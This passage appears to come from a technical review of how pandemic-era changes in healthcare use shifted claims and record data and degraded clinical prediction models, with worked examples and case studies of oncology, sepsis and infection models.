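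Cortez, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Short-term, Long-term, and Preventive Care Delivery*, used a national audit in which about 4,800 US clinicians a month record their patients' diagnoses and treatments. Telemedicine accounted for 1% of visits in 2018 and 2019 and 20% in the last quarter of 2020. It replaced office care for long-term conditions much better than it replaced preventive care. From April to June 2020, counting office and remote visits together, care for long-term conditions was 16% below its usual level and preventive care was 34% below. Only 2.7% of remote visits from April onward involved a preventive diagnosis. Entries from checkups and immunizations were therefore missing from patients' histories more often than entries for illnesses already under treatment.

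In the audit data that Cortez and colleagues used, visits from October to December were still 27% below the usual level, compared with only 5% to 6% below in the scheduling data that Mehrotra and colleagues used. The gap may be partly because the audit total covers only the 100 most common diagnoses and is extrapolated from a sample of clinicians. The scheduling data are probably better for estimating the number of visits, and the audit is probably better for showing what the visits were for.

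### Mammograms, X-rays, nursing care and chemotherapy

Screening mammograms, physical therapy, eye care and panels of lab tests all became less common in the claims. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the US guidance of April 2020 to postpone non-urgent services. Recorded activity also fell in Salford, England, where Williams and colleagues counted every code that doctors entered, from symptoms to prescriptions. The weekly total dropped to about the level of a normal Christmas and stayed there from mid-March to the end of May, when their data end.

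Chest X-rays with two views became less common, probably because fewer people went to emergency departments. Those with a single view became more common, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the portable machines that hospitals used to examine the lungs of COVID-19 patients. Both inputs would shift in a model that treats them as separate features. If the developer had merged them into a single "chest X-ray" feature, much of the change might have canceled out, but the merged feature would have hidden a change in who was having X-rays.

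Nursing care also declined. Ji and colleagues suggest outbreaks among nursing staff as the likely reason, which fits the staff shortages that nursing homes reported. Postponed operations may also have contributed, because they leave hospitals with fewer patients to send to nursing homes. The codes that Ji and colleagues group under nursing care elsewhere in the study include the first assessment of a new nursing-home resident, so there could be fewer of these assessments even in a fully staffed home.

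The decline in chemotherapy is the most surprising, because patients already in cancer treatment seem to have kept most of their appointments. Ji and colleagues take it as a sign of delayed cancer care, but the review they cite is about screening, not treatment. Even a very small decline would be statistically significant in data of this size, so nearly all patients could have continued treatment as planned. Fewer patients may also have started chemotherapy because fewer were diagnosed with cancer.

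### Fewer diagnosis codes, more prescriptions

Ji and colleagues found that claims for several common chronic conditions became less frequent in 2020, while prescriptions for the drugs that treat them became more frequent. This happened with diabetes and metformin, high blood pressure and hydrochlorothiazide, and high cholesterol and two statins. They conclude that about as many people had these illnesses as before but fewer saw a doctor about them. Insurers usually receive diagnosis codes on the bill for a visit, whereas a refill requires only a pharmacy.

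National data support the part about prescriptions. *Receipt of Medications for Chronic Disease* reports that people in traditional Medicare filled 2.07% more prescriptions for five groups of chronic disease drugs in 2020 than in 2019. Fills of statins and of two common types of blood pressure drug jumped in March and dipped in May. Clement, Jacobi and Greenwood (2021), in *Patient access to chronic medications during the Covid-19 pandemic*, analyzed 9.4 billion US prescription claims and found more fills in March 2020 than in any earlier month in their data. Patients were evidently stocking up. Stocking up in March can explain only a small part of the rise in the Philadelphia claims, because only one of the nine monthly rows from April to December, the April 1 row, covers March.

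Statins may be a special case. Ji and colleagues note that health systems began offering $50 heart scans in June 2019, and that finding enough calcium in the arteries is a reason to prescribe a statin. They also cite a study in which doctors prescribed statins more often in remote visits than in person in April and May 2020. Neither explanation applies to metformin or hydrochlorothiazide, so the broader interpretation still seems right for patients who already had a prescription.

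First prescriptions of metformin fell sharply in Salford in spring 2020, so prescribing did not hold steady for people who were falling ill for the first time. Total prescriptions can look steady despite such a drop, because known patients refilling their prescriptions greatly outnumber new patients in any month.

A model's predictions depend on which features occur together, as well as how often each one occurs. A typical patient with diabetes in the 2019 data might have had both a diabetes code and metformin in the months after a visit. A logistic regression could have divided the risk between the two, say 60% to the code and 40% to the drug. If the same patient refills the metformin in May 2020 but skips the visit, no diabetes code is recorded, and the model adds only the drug's share. The patient gets a lower risk score, although the refill shows that they still have diabetes.

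### Outcome rates

An outcome rate here is the share of rows in which the event appears in the next three months. Ji and colleagues report that many of these rates changed in 2020. The colonoscopy rate fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, so a model that kept predicting the 2019 rate would have overestimated the number of colonoscopies by 50%.

Rates of first diagnosis fell outside England too (see the previous section for the English figures). In Catalonia, primary care doctors recorded 14% to 42% fewer new cases of the main long-term conditions in 2020, according to *Decline and uneven recovery from 7 common long-term conditions*. The South Korean figures include people diagnosed in earlier years, so they can rise even while new diagnoses slow down. *Impact of COVID-19 on national health screening participation and chronic disease detection* reports that the share of people with a diagnosis of high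 blood pressure rose from 33.6% in 2019 to 34.1% in 2020, and the share with diabetes from 22.3% to 22.7%.

These comparisons make it unlikely that the fall in outcome rates was limited to one Philadelphia insurer, but its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Friedman and colleagues note that the insurer's claims exclude people with Medicaid, traditional Medicare or no insurance, as well as care that nobody billed. The pandemic also reached Philadelphia early, and Weiner and colleagues found that outpatient contacts fell about twice as much in the worst-hit states as elsewhere.

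A task could shift even when its outcome rate did not change. The rate of first headache diagnoses was about 0.51% in both years, yet the 2019 model fell behind. The mix of patients who received the diagnosis, or the features that preceded it, must have changed.

### Why a before-and-after check misses colonoscopy

For colonoscopy, the 2019 model had a higher AUC on 2020 data than on 2019 data, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still. Comparing the 2019 model's performance between the two years would have missed this gap.

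Ji and colleagues do not explain why the old model improved, but a change in who had colonoscopies could explain it. Suppose that in 2019 half of the colonoscopies were for people with symptoms and half were routine screening. People with symptoms have recent visits and tests, so the model ranks them above members who had no colonoscopy 80% of the time. Healthy people due for screening have few recent records, so the model ranks them above those members only 60% of the time. The model's AUC is the average of the two, 0.70. Now suppose that two-thirds of the screening disappears and the other colonoscopies continue. The colonoscopy rate falls from 1.2% to 0.8%, as it did in the claims, and three-quarters of the remaining patients have symptoms. The AUC rises to 0.75 although the model is unchanged.

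The ranking percentages are invented, but they show how an outcome can become easier to predict. A model trained on 2020 data could use this further by giving less weight to screening age and more to symptoms, and might reach 0.78. The before-and-after check would show that the older model had gained 0.05, while a comparison with the new model would show that it was 0.03 short.

The check can also raise a false alarm. One lab outcome was a high prothrombin time, which means blood is slow to clot. The 2019 model's AUC for this outcome fell in 2020, but a model trained on 2020 data did about equally badly. That year's patients were harder to rank, and retraining would not have helped.

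Across all years, the before-and-after check picked out 72 tasks and the comparison with a new model picked out 98, with only 37 in common. The before-and-after check is the right one for a doctor who relies on the predictions and wants to know whether they have become less accurate. The comparison with a new model shows whether the old one is worth replacing.

### The subgroups that almost every task had

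A model's average performance can stay the same while its performance worsens for some patients, so Ji and colleagues searched every task for an affected subgroup. They found one in 93.0% of the 1,010 tasks. The tasks come from all years, so this figure does not measure the pandemic's effect.

The search first marked each row 1 if the new model's prediction was closer than the old model's to what had happened, and 0 otherwise. It then trained a decision tree, which sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict which rows were marked 1. The rows the tree selected formed the subgroup, which could contain up to 75% of all rows. The subgroup counted as affected if the new model was significantly better inside it, by more than 0.01 AUC on held-out patients, and the earlier comparison had shown no clear advantage outside it.

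The tree could split on the outcome as well as the features. Ji and colleagues justify this with the example of cancer screening that begins at 45 instead of 50. The old model would miss cancers in people aged 45 to 50, so the affected group is people of that age who turn out to have cancer. A hospital can identify this group afterwards, but not when it makes the prediction, because it doesn't yet know who has cancer.

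Using the outcome to define subgroups also makes it too easy to find one where the new model does better. Two models could be equally good overall even if the new one gives a little more weight to knee pain and the old one to back pain. The new model will then do better in a group made up of people with knee pain who had the outcome and people with back pain who did not, simply because of how the group was chosen. Testing on held-out patients doesn't prevent this, because the tree also uses their outcomes to decide who belongs to the group.

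The result also depends heavily on the use of decision trees. In a trial on the five most common diagnoses over three years, trees found an affected subgroup in 14 of 15 tasks. Logistic regression and random forests found none, even though logistic regression was better at identifying the rows marked 1. Ji and colleagues chose trees because they wanted to find affected subgroups, and that choice makes a high percentage more likely.

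The researchers checked whether the row-by-row differences were more than noise. For one outcome, training in self-care in 2016, they compared models from two different years and then two models from the same year. The predictions differed more between years, as would be expected if something had changed. Running the entire search on pairs of models from the same year would be a stronger test, since any subgroup it found would be a false alarm.

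## Was this covariate shift in the strict sense?

For most health-record models, the disruption was not covariate shift in the strict sense. The features changed in 2020, but covariate shift also requires P(Y|X), the risk given those features, to stay the same. When people see doctors less, more sick people have records that look healthy, so the risk for patients with healthy-looking records rises.

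There is still a reasonable case for calling this covariate shift, because much of what changed in the records had nothing to do with disease. This looks like the textbook example, in which a model meets a different mix of patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), for instance, trains a model on intensive care patients at one US hospital and evaluates it at others where patients are older, younger or of different ethnic backgrounds.

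In a strict covariate shift, patients with the same record would have the same chance of the outcome before and during the pandemic. That may not hold when the reasons behind a record change. In 2019, a 60-year-old woman with no mammogram in the past two years had probably chosen to skip it. In late 2020, a woman with the same record might have always gone for screening until the hospital canceled her appointment. These two women may have different chances of a cancer diagnosis.

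The 781 changed features that Ji and colleagues found show that P(X) changed, but they can't establish covariate shift, because P(X) also changes under several other kinds of shift. Formal tests for covariate shift have the same limit. As *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out, these tests compare the features from two periods and assume that P(Y|X) has not changed.

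### Domain shift

Ji and colleagues propose domain shift as a shared reason for many of the 2020 changes. They write U for a patient's true health, which nobody observes directly. U affects both the outcome Y and the recorded features X. Under domain shift, only P(X|U), the way a given state of health shows up in the record, changes between the two years. For example, diabetes is as common and as dangerous as before, but fewer people with it have a recent diabetes code.

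Their Theorem 3 gives the consequence for a model. The risk for patients with a given record x is an average over all the states of health that could lie behind it:

P(Y|x) = [Σ P(Y|u) · P(x|u) · P(u)] / [Σ P(x|u) · P(u)]

Both sums run over the possible states of health u. Suppose P(U) and P(Y|U) stay the same. If P(x|u) also stays the same, every term is unchanged and so is the risk. If P(x|u) changes, the average can weight the sick and the well differently, so the risk may change. The risk still stays the same in the special case where a record becomes rarer by the same factor for every state of health, because the factor cancels out.

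The theorem therefore suggests building models on features whose link to health did not change. Ji and colleagues tried drug features for this reason, but this did not work for the outcome they tested.

The formula also assumes that once a patient's true health is known, the record gives no further information about the outcome. That is doubtful in medicine, because a prescription can prevent the outcome and a visit can lead to the diagnosis the model is meant to predict.

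### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a certain condition. Over a year, 20% of those with the condition and 2% of the others have a serious event, which makes 200 + 180 = 380 events. The patients' health is the same in 2019 and 2020, but doctors record a code for the condition in 80% of affected patients in 2019 and 50% in 2020. They never record it for anyone else.

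| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code | 800 | 500 |
| Events among them | 160 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Patients without the code | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| Events among them | 220 (2.4%) | 280 (2.9%) |

The risk for patients with the code stays at 20%, because all of them have the condition in both years. The risk for patients without it rises from 2.4% to 2.9%, because this group now includes 500 people with the condition instead of 200. P(Y|X) has changed, so this is not covariate shift. It isn't label shift either, because the event is as common as before.

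A model trained on the 2019 data would predict a 20% risk for the 500 patients with the code and 2.4% for the other 9,500. That amounts to about 327 events, or an average risk of 3.3%, while the true rate is 3.8%. If the hospital flags everyone with the code, it catches 100 of the 380 events (26%), compared with 160 (42%) the year before. A doctor who sees only flagged patients would notice nothing wrong, because one in five of them still has the event.

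The AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.61. Retraining on 2020 data would correct the 2.4% to 2.9%, but the new model would rank patients in the same order, so it would have the same AUC. The AUC-based test that Ji and colleagues used would therefore detect no shift here. With more features, retraining could also improve the ranking, for instance by giving more weight to a drug that patients kept refilling.

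### Missingness shift

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) treats this problem formally. Its motivating example is a regional healthcare provider whose records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. CDC data put the true vaccination rate among adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums that did not report it to the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in patients' health.

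Missingness shift assumes that each patient has true features and an outcome, whose joint distribution is the same in both periods. A mask of ones and zeros multiplies the features, and each zero erases one entry. Only the way the mask is generated changes between periods. This is narrower than domain shift, because a mask can delete an entry, such as a diabetes code, but can't change an office visit into a video call.

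Whether missingness shift counts as covariate shift depends on whether the model can tell "absent" from "nobody looked". Suppose the record in the worked example also shows whether a doctor assessed the patient, and that doctors assess 80% of all patients in 2019 and 50% in 2020, regardless of their health. There are now three kinds of record:

- Assessed, with the code: 20% risk
- Assessed, without the code: 2% risk
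- Not assessed: 3.8% risk, the average for everyone

These risks are the same in both years and only the group sizes change, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. The 2019 model now predicts the correct average of 3.8%. Zhou and colleagues prove the general result when the gaps arise at random or depend only on features that are never missing, such as age.

That requirement is hard to meet. If doctors in 2020 had assessed 60% of people with the condition and 40% of everyone else, because those who felt ill were more likely to come in, the risk for unassessed patients would have fallen from 3.8% to 3.2%. P(Y|X) would then have changed again despite the extra feature.

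In their claims data, Ji and colleagues included a feature for whether a doctor had ordered each lab test, but no equivalent feature for diagnoses. A zero for diabetes could therefore mean either that the patient did not have it or that no one had billed for it recently. Features for office visits would partly distinguish the two cases.

When missing values aren't marked as missing, Zhou and colleagues show that missingness shift is neither covariate shift nor label shift, and that a linear model can do worse than predicting the average for everyone. In one simulation, two features reflected the same hidden condition, much as a diabetes code and metformin do, and the feature that was usually missing differed between training and use. The unadjusted linear model's squared error was 1.26 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 1 for predicting the average and 0.18 for a linear model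 trained on data from the new setting. Boosted trees lost no accuracy, probably because they can learn that either feature alone is enough. A tree-based model might therefore have stayed accurate when diabetes codes were missing, as long as metformin refills were still in the record.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no outcomes from the new period. In the worked example, the share of patients with the code falls from 8% to 5%, a drop of 37.5%. Deleting 37.5% of the codes at random from the 2019 data and retraining gives the correct 2.9% for patients without the code.

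But this correction assumes the whole drop came from lost records. If the condition had become rarer, affecting 6.25% of patients instead of 10%, and doctors still coded 80% of cases, 5% of patients would also have the code. The risk for patients without the code would be 2.2%, though, so the correction would move the model in the wrong direction. Zhou and colleagues prove that the features alone are generally not enough to determine how much is missing. For example, a feature that is true of half the patients but missing half the time looks the same in the data as one that is true of a quarter and always recorded.

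The correction did not work on real records. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict death within 48 hours at one hospital's intensive care unit and applied it to another's. The unadjusted model had an AUC of 0.59, and the two adjusted versions had 0.54 and 0.56. The hospitals probably differed in many ways besides missing data, so this is a weak test of how the method would perform within one hospital over time. But Zhou and colleagues also suspect that doctors skipped tests depending on the patient's condition, which would have been a problem in 2020 too.

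### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The discussion so far has covered only missing features, but outcomes can also go unrecorded. A first diagnosis of diabetes requires a visit, while a death reaches a registry whether or not the patient saw a doctor. Domain shift assumes that P(Y|U) stays fixed, but P(Y|U) changes if Y is a recorded diagnosis and fewer people are having the visits that produce one. Ji and colleagues accept that domain shift alone does not account for the outcomes whose frequency changed in 2020.

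Missing outcomes can make a model that underestimates risk appear to overestimate it. Suppose that in the 2020 version of the worked example, only 70% of the 380 events reach the record. The hospital sees 266 events, compares them with the 327 that the model predicted, and concludes that the model overestimates risk by 23%. The model actually underestimates risk by 14%, and recalibrating it to the recorded events would make the underestimate larger.

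A fall in recorded outcomes can also mean that fewer events took place, but this is unlikely for diseases that develop slowly. Williams and colleagues point out that most of the conditions they studied develop over many years, so their true incidence could hardly have halved in one spring. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of long-term conditions in Wales* reports that doctors made about 168 fewer diagnoses of type 2 diabetes per 100,000 people than expected in 2020. Type 2 can go unnoticed for years. For type 1, which usually makes people acutely ill, the estimated shortfall was zero. However, type 1 is much rarer, and the uncertainty range runs up to 7 missed diagnoses per 100,000, which could be a sizable share of its cases.

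The English figures follow the same pattern. Russell and colleagues found especially large drops in diagnoses of conditions that doctors confirm with a planned test, such as lung function tests for COPD and bone scans for osteoporosis. These diagnoses fell mostly because testing stopped, rather than because fewer people had the diseases.

The fall in heart attack admissions is harder to interpret. *Acute Myocardial Infarction During the COVID-19 Pandemic* lists fear of infection and strained ambulance services among the possible reasons, but also the decline in influenza, which can trigger heart attacks. If patients were arriving too late, a larger share of those admitted should have died. *Continued decline in the incidence of myocardial infarction beyond the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the death rate among patients admitted with cardiovascular disease rose in the United States, but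 that studies in several European countries found no increase.

Admissions data are not enough because they leave out deaths outside the hospital. In Italy, people admitted with heart attacks were about as likely to die within a year as before, but deaths from heart attacks outside the hospital rose well above the expected level, according to *Observed and expected overall mortality for acute myocardial infarction*. In Mexico, deaths from diabetes fell by 17.8% in hospitals and rose by 89.4% elsewhere, according to *Diabetes-related excess mortality in Mexico*. The total rose from an average of 101,496 a year to 148,437. To a model trained on hospital deaths, diabetes would have appeared less deadly in a year when it killed far more people. Some of these deaths may have been undiagnosed COVID-19, since the count excludes only deaths with COVID-19 as the primary cause on the certificate.

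### Changes in patients' real risk

The best direct evidence that P(Y|X) changed comes from Weinberger, Bhaskaran and colleagues (2023), in *Excess mortality in US Veterans during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They followed 5.9 million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and compared death rates in the two years before and the two years after March 2020. Among patients with the same age, demographics, recorded illnesses and frailty score, the death rate was 25% higher during the pandemic.

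Records lost in 2020 can't explain this, because Weinberger and colleagues based the pandemic-period analysis on diagnoses and lab results from the two years before March 1, 2020, when care was still running normally. The increase was largest, at 44%, for patients with no recorded illness on a standard list. The worked example had a similar rise among patients without the code, but the likelier reason here is that these patients started at low risk, so any added danger was large by comparison.

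COVID-19 itself caused much of the increase, though it's hard to say how much. When Weinberger and colleagues stopped following patients at their first recorded infection, the increase shrank only to 19%. But 11.4% of patients had a recorded infection, while a national study of blood donors estimated that 28.8% of people had been infected by December 2021. Many of the remaining deaths could therefore be from COVID-19. *A comprehensive analysis of all-cause and cause-specific excess deaths in 30 countries* attributes 76% of excess deaths in 2020 to the virus.

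Missed care probably made some illnesses more dangerous. *Trends in diabetic ketoacidosis‐ and hyperosmolar hyperglycemic state‐related mortality* cites reports that blood sugar control worsened during the pandemic. It also cites a meta-analysis in which children's risk of severe ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, was 44% to 76% higher. This is a change in P(Y|U) if U means only "has diabetes", but a change in P(U) if U includes how well the diabetes is controlled. Theorem 3 holds both fixed, so it fits neither case. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) deals with a change in P(U) and notes that neither covariate shift nor label shift applies when the hidden variable affects both features and outcomes.

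The people who still came for care may also have been sicker. If those with mild chest pain stayed home in April 2020, an emergency visit for chest pain would have meant a higher risk than it had a year earlier. The mixed findings on heart attack deaths suggest this happened in some countries but not others.

### When the name is close enough

"Covariate shift" is a fair approximation for a model that predicts deaths recorded in a registry and whose inputs include whether a patient had any contact with care. This holds only if contact fell for reasons unrelated to health and patients' real risk barely changed. Cancer comes closest to meeting the second condition, since the 30-country analysis found no excess in cancer deaths in 2020 and veterans with metastatic cancer had no apparent excess mortality. The term fits poorly for a model that predicts first diagnoses from the past month's codes,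 because both the features and the outcome depend on visits.

To separate the causes, researchers need data that don't depend on patients' decisions to seek care, or data that show how ill patients were when they sought it.

| Possible change | Data that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Illness present but not coded | Drug refills, later diagnoses, examinations of a random sample of patients |
| Event happened but went unrecorded | Death registries, records from other providers |
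| Fewer true events | Registries that also count events outside the hospital, rates of known triggers such as influenza |
| Worse disease control | Blood sugar or blood pressure in a random sample, measured before and after |
| Only sicker patients came | Severity on arrival, time from first symptoms to care |
| Deaths from COVID-19 | Causes of death, infection tests, antibody surveys |

The random sample would be the most useful because it measures health directly, but ordinary claims and health records don't contain one. Later diagnoses are the next best evidence. Type 2 diabetes diagnoses in England eventually caught up, which suggests that most of the cases missing in 2020 were real but diagnosed late. Later records can also mislead. Depression diagnoses fell again after 2022, but Russell and colleagues note that new claims for disability benefits for mental health conditions rose by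 190% between 2019/20 and 2023/24. Doctors had partly switched to codes for symptoms such as low mood, and more people were referring themselves to therapy without seeing a doctor first.

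## What happened to models already in use?

Most models that researchers followed through 2020 still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but the number of patients they flagged changed sharply. A cancer model in Pennsylvania flagged fewer patients and missed more of the patients who later died. A sepsis alert went off more often in 24 US hospitals, even though they had a third fewer patients.

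Only these two models were influencing care at the time. A second cancer model and a model for hospital infections ran silently, scoring patients every day without showing clinicians the results. Researchers in Munich and Southampton tested their models afterwards on stored records. Such tests show what a model would have predicted but miss any faults in a live data feed.

The pandemic could affect these models because patients put off routine care and because patients with COVID-19 arrived. Delayed care probably matters more in a cancer clinic, while both changes occur at once in a hospital.

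### Fewer warnings for cancer patients in Pennsylvania

Since January 2019, the University of Pennsylvania's health system has used a model to encourage oncologists to talk with seriously ill patients about the care they would want near the end of life. Each Thursday, the model estimates the risk of death within 180 days for patients with upcoming appointments. Clinicians receive a prompt if the risk is at least 10%. The model is a set of boosted decision trees, and it had an AUC of 0.89 when researchers first tested it on new patients.

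*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 visits to 18 oncology clinics in one health system. It compares January 2019 to February 2020 with June to December 2020 and treats March to May 2020 as a transition. The share of visits that the model classed as high-risk fell from 35.0% to 28.2%, and the mean predicted risk fell from 13.2% to 11.0%. Among patients who died within 180 days, the share the model had flagged (its sensitivity) fell from 58.8% to 42.3%.

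The timing of the change suggests that the pandemic caused it. The share of high-risk visits had been falling by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, then dropped by nearly 7 points. It then rose by 0.83 points a month, a pace at which it would have taken about eight months to return to its old level. The model's aging alone would not explain that rise.

### What the missing blood tests explain

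The share of visits with no preceding blood test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. To check whether a change in patients explained the increase, Parikh and colleagues used pre-pandemic data to predict testing from patients' demographics and illnesses. They predicted tests before 81.2% of the later visits but found them before 75.9%.

In the later period, the mean predicted risk was 1.5% for visits without recent blood tests and 14.0% for visits with them. The model gave untested patients almost identical scores, with the middle half between 1.2% and 1.4%. These patients had almost no chance of reaching the 10% threshold, however ill they were.

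The missing tests can account for roughly a third of the fall in mean risk. This is a rough estimate from the published figures, not a result that Parikh and colleagues report. The share of visits without tests rose by 6.4 percentage points, and predicted risk was 12.5 points lower at those visits than at visits with tests, which lowers the average by 0.064 × 12.5 = 0.8 points. The other 1.4 points of the 2.2-point fall came from lower scores among patients who did have tests, whose mean predicted risk fell from about 16% to 14%.

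Even 0.8 is probably too high, because patients who could safely skip a test were presumably healthier than average and would have scored below 14% if tested. If patients who were going to die lost their tests as often as everyone else, a similar calculation for sensitivity gives a loss of about 5 of the 16.5 points. The preprint does not compare the death rates of untested patients before and during the pandemic, which would be the direct check.

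Telemedicine explains less, even though it grew from almost nothing to 26.4% of visits. The mean predicted risk was 10.3% for remote visits and 11.2% for in-person visits. Even if that whole difference were an error, it would lower the overall average by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### How sensitivity can fall while the AUC holds

The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), also reports a substantial and sustained decline in the number of high-risk patients the model identified, but no marked decline in calibration or overall discrimination (how well the model ranks patients by risk). The preprint had concluded that the model's performance "declined substantially". The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different measures.

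If most scores drop together, the AUC stays about the same, but fewer patients reach the 10% threshold. Sensitivity and the number of false alarms therefore both fall. The extra untested patients should have lowered the AUC a little because the model can barely rank them, but they made up only 6.4% of visits and many were probably at low risk.

Calibration could stay about the same because the model had overestimated risk from the start. Physician's Weekly reported that in the original validation, the predictions were accurate up to a risk of 10% but too high above that. In the preprint's figures, the mean predicted risk was 13.2% and the observed death rate 7.4% before the pandemic, compared with 11.0% and 6.4% in the later period. The overestimate shrank slightly, from 78% to 72% of the observed rate.

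These figures suggest that patients seen in late 2020 may really have been at lower risk. If the mean prediction had fallen in proportion to the observed death rate, it would have dropped to 11.4%, close to the actual mean of 11.0%. Parikh and colleagues caution that they may have missed some deaths in the later period. They argue that counting more deaths would probably have lowered sensitivity further, but that holds only if the model had flagged a smaller share of the patients whose deaths they missed than of those whose deaths they counted.

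The fall in sensitivity is also less certain than it looks. Parikh and colleagues calculated it only from patients who appeared in just one of the two periods, using each patient's first visit. Many of the pre-pandemic patients were already in treatment when the study began in January 2019, so the model had months of their test results. Those who appeared only in the later period were mostly new to the clinics or had been away for more than a year. The model would probably have missed more of these patients in any year. When Parikh and colleagues used a random visit instead of the first, sensitivity fell from 71.5% to 59.8%, a smaller drop but still a large one. The decline in high-risk visits is not affected by this problem because it covers all visits.

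COVID-19 itself probably played a small part. The patients' age, race, insurance, recorded illnesses and average lab values barely changed. Some may have died of the virus, which a model trained earlier could not have predicted, but the death rate fell, so there were probably few such deaths.

### A dip at a second cancer center

City of Hope, a cancer center near Los Angeles, started a silent trial of its own model in October 2019. The model predicts death within 90 days from 493 features, including blood tests, weight and diagnoses. In *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022) report that the model's AUC across all patients fell in late spring 2020 and rose again in the summer, but they do not give the size of the drop. From March through August, the center deferred visits or moved them to telehealth.

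Among 2,041 patients with metastatic solid tumors, the model's monthly results fluctuated without a clear pattern. Zachariah and colleagues suggest that this group changed less over time. That would fit the evidence that patients already in cancer treatment kept most of their appointments. However, monthly results for a group this size would be noisy anyway.

The dip in AUC was temporary. *Prospective Evaluation of a 90-day Mortality Prediction Model* (Rossi, Roberts and Zachariah) reports an AUC of 0.86 for all of 2020 and 0.85 for February to September 2021, after the model went live. The team retrained the model several times during 2020, so both retraining and the return of patients may have contributed to the summer recovery.

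City of Hope's model makes a prediction only when certain new lab results arrive, so a patient who stops having blood tests gets no new score. The Pennsylvania model gives such a patient a low score instead. Giving no score avoids false reassurance, but it also leaves the patient out of the AUC calculation. If many very ill patients had stayed home in April 2020, the evaluation would not have counted the model's failure to flag them.

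### More sepsis alerts from fewer patients

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the large health-record software vendor Epic Systems, gives hospital patients a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis within six hours. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how often the score reached 6, a typical alert threshold, with at most one alert per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals, which belong to four health systems, by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

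| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Wong and colleagues say canceled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain why a larger share of patients had alerts.

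The weekly figures help to separate the effect of sending healthier patients home from that of seriously ill patients arriving. Sending healthier patients home can raise the share of patients with alerts but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%, so any higher share requires new alerts. Patient numbers fell first. Two weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 32% fewer patients than at the start but only 9% more alerts. In the following week, patient numbers barely changed and alerts rose by 31%. Reduced routine care probably explains most of the early rise in the share, and the arrival of seriously ill patients, many presumably with COVID-19, most of the later rise.

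Nurses at the University of Michigan reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues cite a 2021 letter on dataset shift by Finlayson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for this episode. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee on such models, gives two possible reasons for the extra alerts: the patients were in more critical condition, and dataset shift may have made the model less accurate.

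The number of alerts is not enough to choose between these reasons, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Even correct alerts could have been of little use, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The pause shows that a model can become unworkable even when nobody has established that its predictions got worse.

### An infection model with two sources of error

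Michigan also had a model for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes intestinal infections and spreads in hospitals. The model is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no features, trained on admissions from 2013 to 2017. It estimates each patient's risk every day. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran it from July 2020 through June 2021 without showing clinicians its predictions, and compared the results with a test on stored data from the previous twelve months. About 0.7% of patients caught the infection, up from 0.6% the year before.

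Stored data differ from live data because staff correct and complete records later. To separate this effect from real changes in the hospital, Ötles and colleagues later extracted the 2020–21 records a second time, using the system that had supplied the stored data.

| | 2019–20, stored data | 2020–21, stored data | 2020–21, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

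The first two columns differ only in the year, and the last two only in the data feed. The change of year raised the AUC by 0.005, and the live feed lowered it by 0.016, for a net loss of 0.011. The uncertainty range for that loss runs from a gain of 0.033 to a loss of 0.056, so how well the model ranks patients may not have changed. The change of year accounted for nearly all of the worsening in the Brier score.

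The live feed failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and the live and stored versions of patients' past medications did not match. In the first half of the trial, replacing the live medication history with the stored one raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787. A hospital that had looked only at the live results might have blamed the pandemic for the lower AUC.

The Brier scores suggest that the model was poorly calibrated, although Ötles and colleagues describe its calibration as fair. Fewer than 1 in 100 patients caught the infection, so giving every patient the average risk would score about 0.007. The model's scores of 0.163 and 0.189 mean that typical predictions were around 40%, partly because the calculation used each patient's highest daily risk score. The "worse calibration" in 2020–21 therefore means that risk scores already far too high as probabilities rose further. The share of flagged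 patients who had the infection fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, as would be expected if more uninfected patients crossed the fixed threshold.

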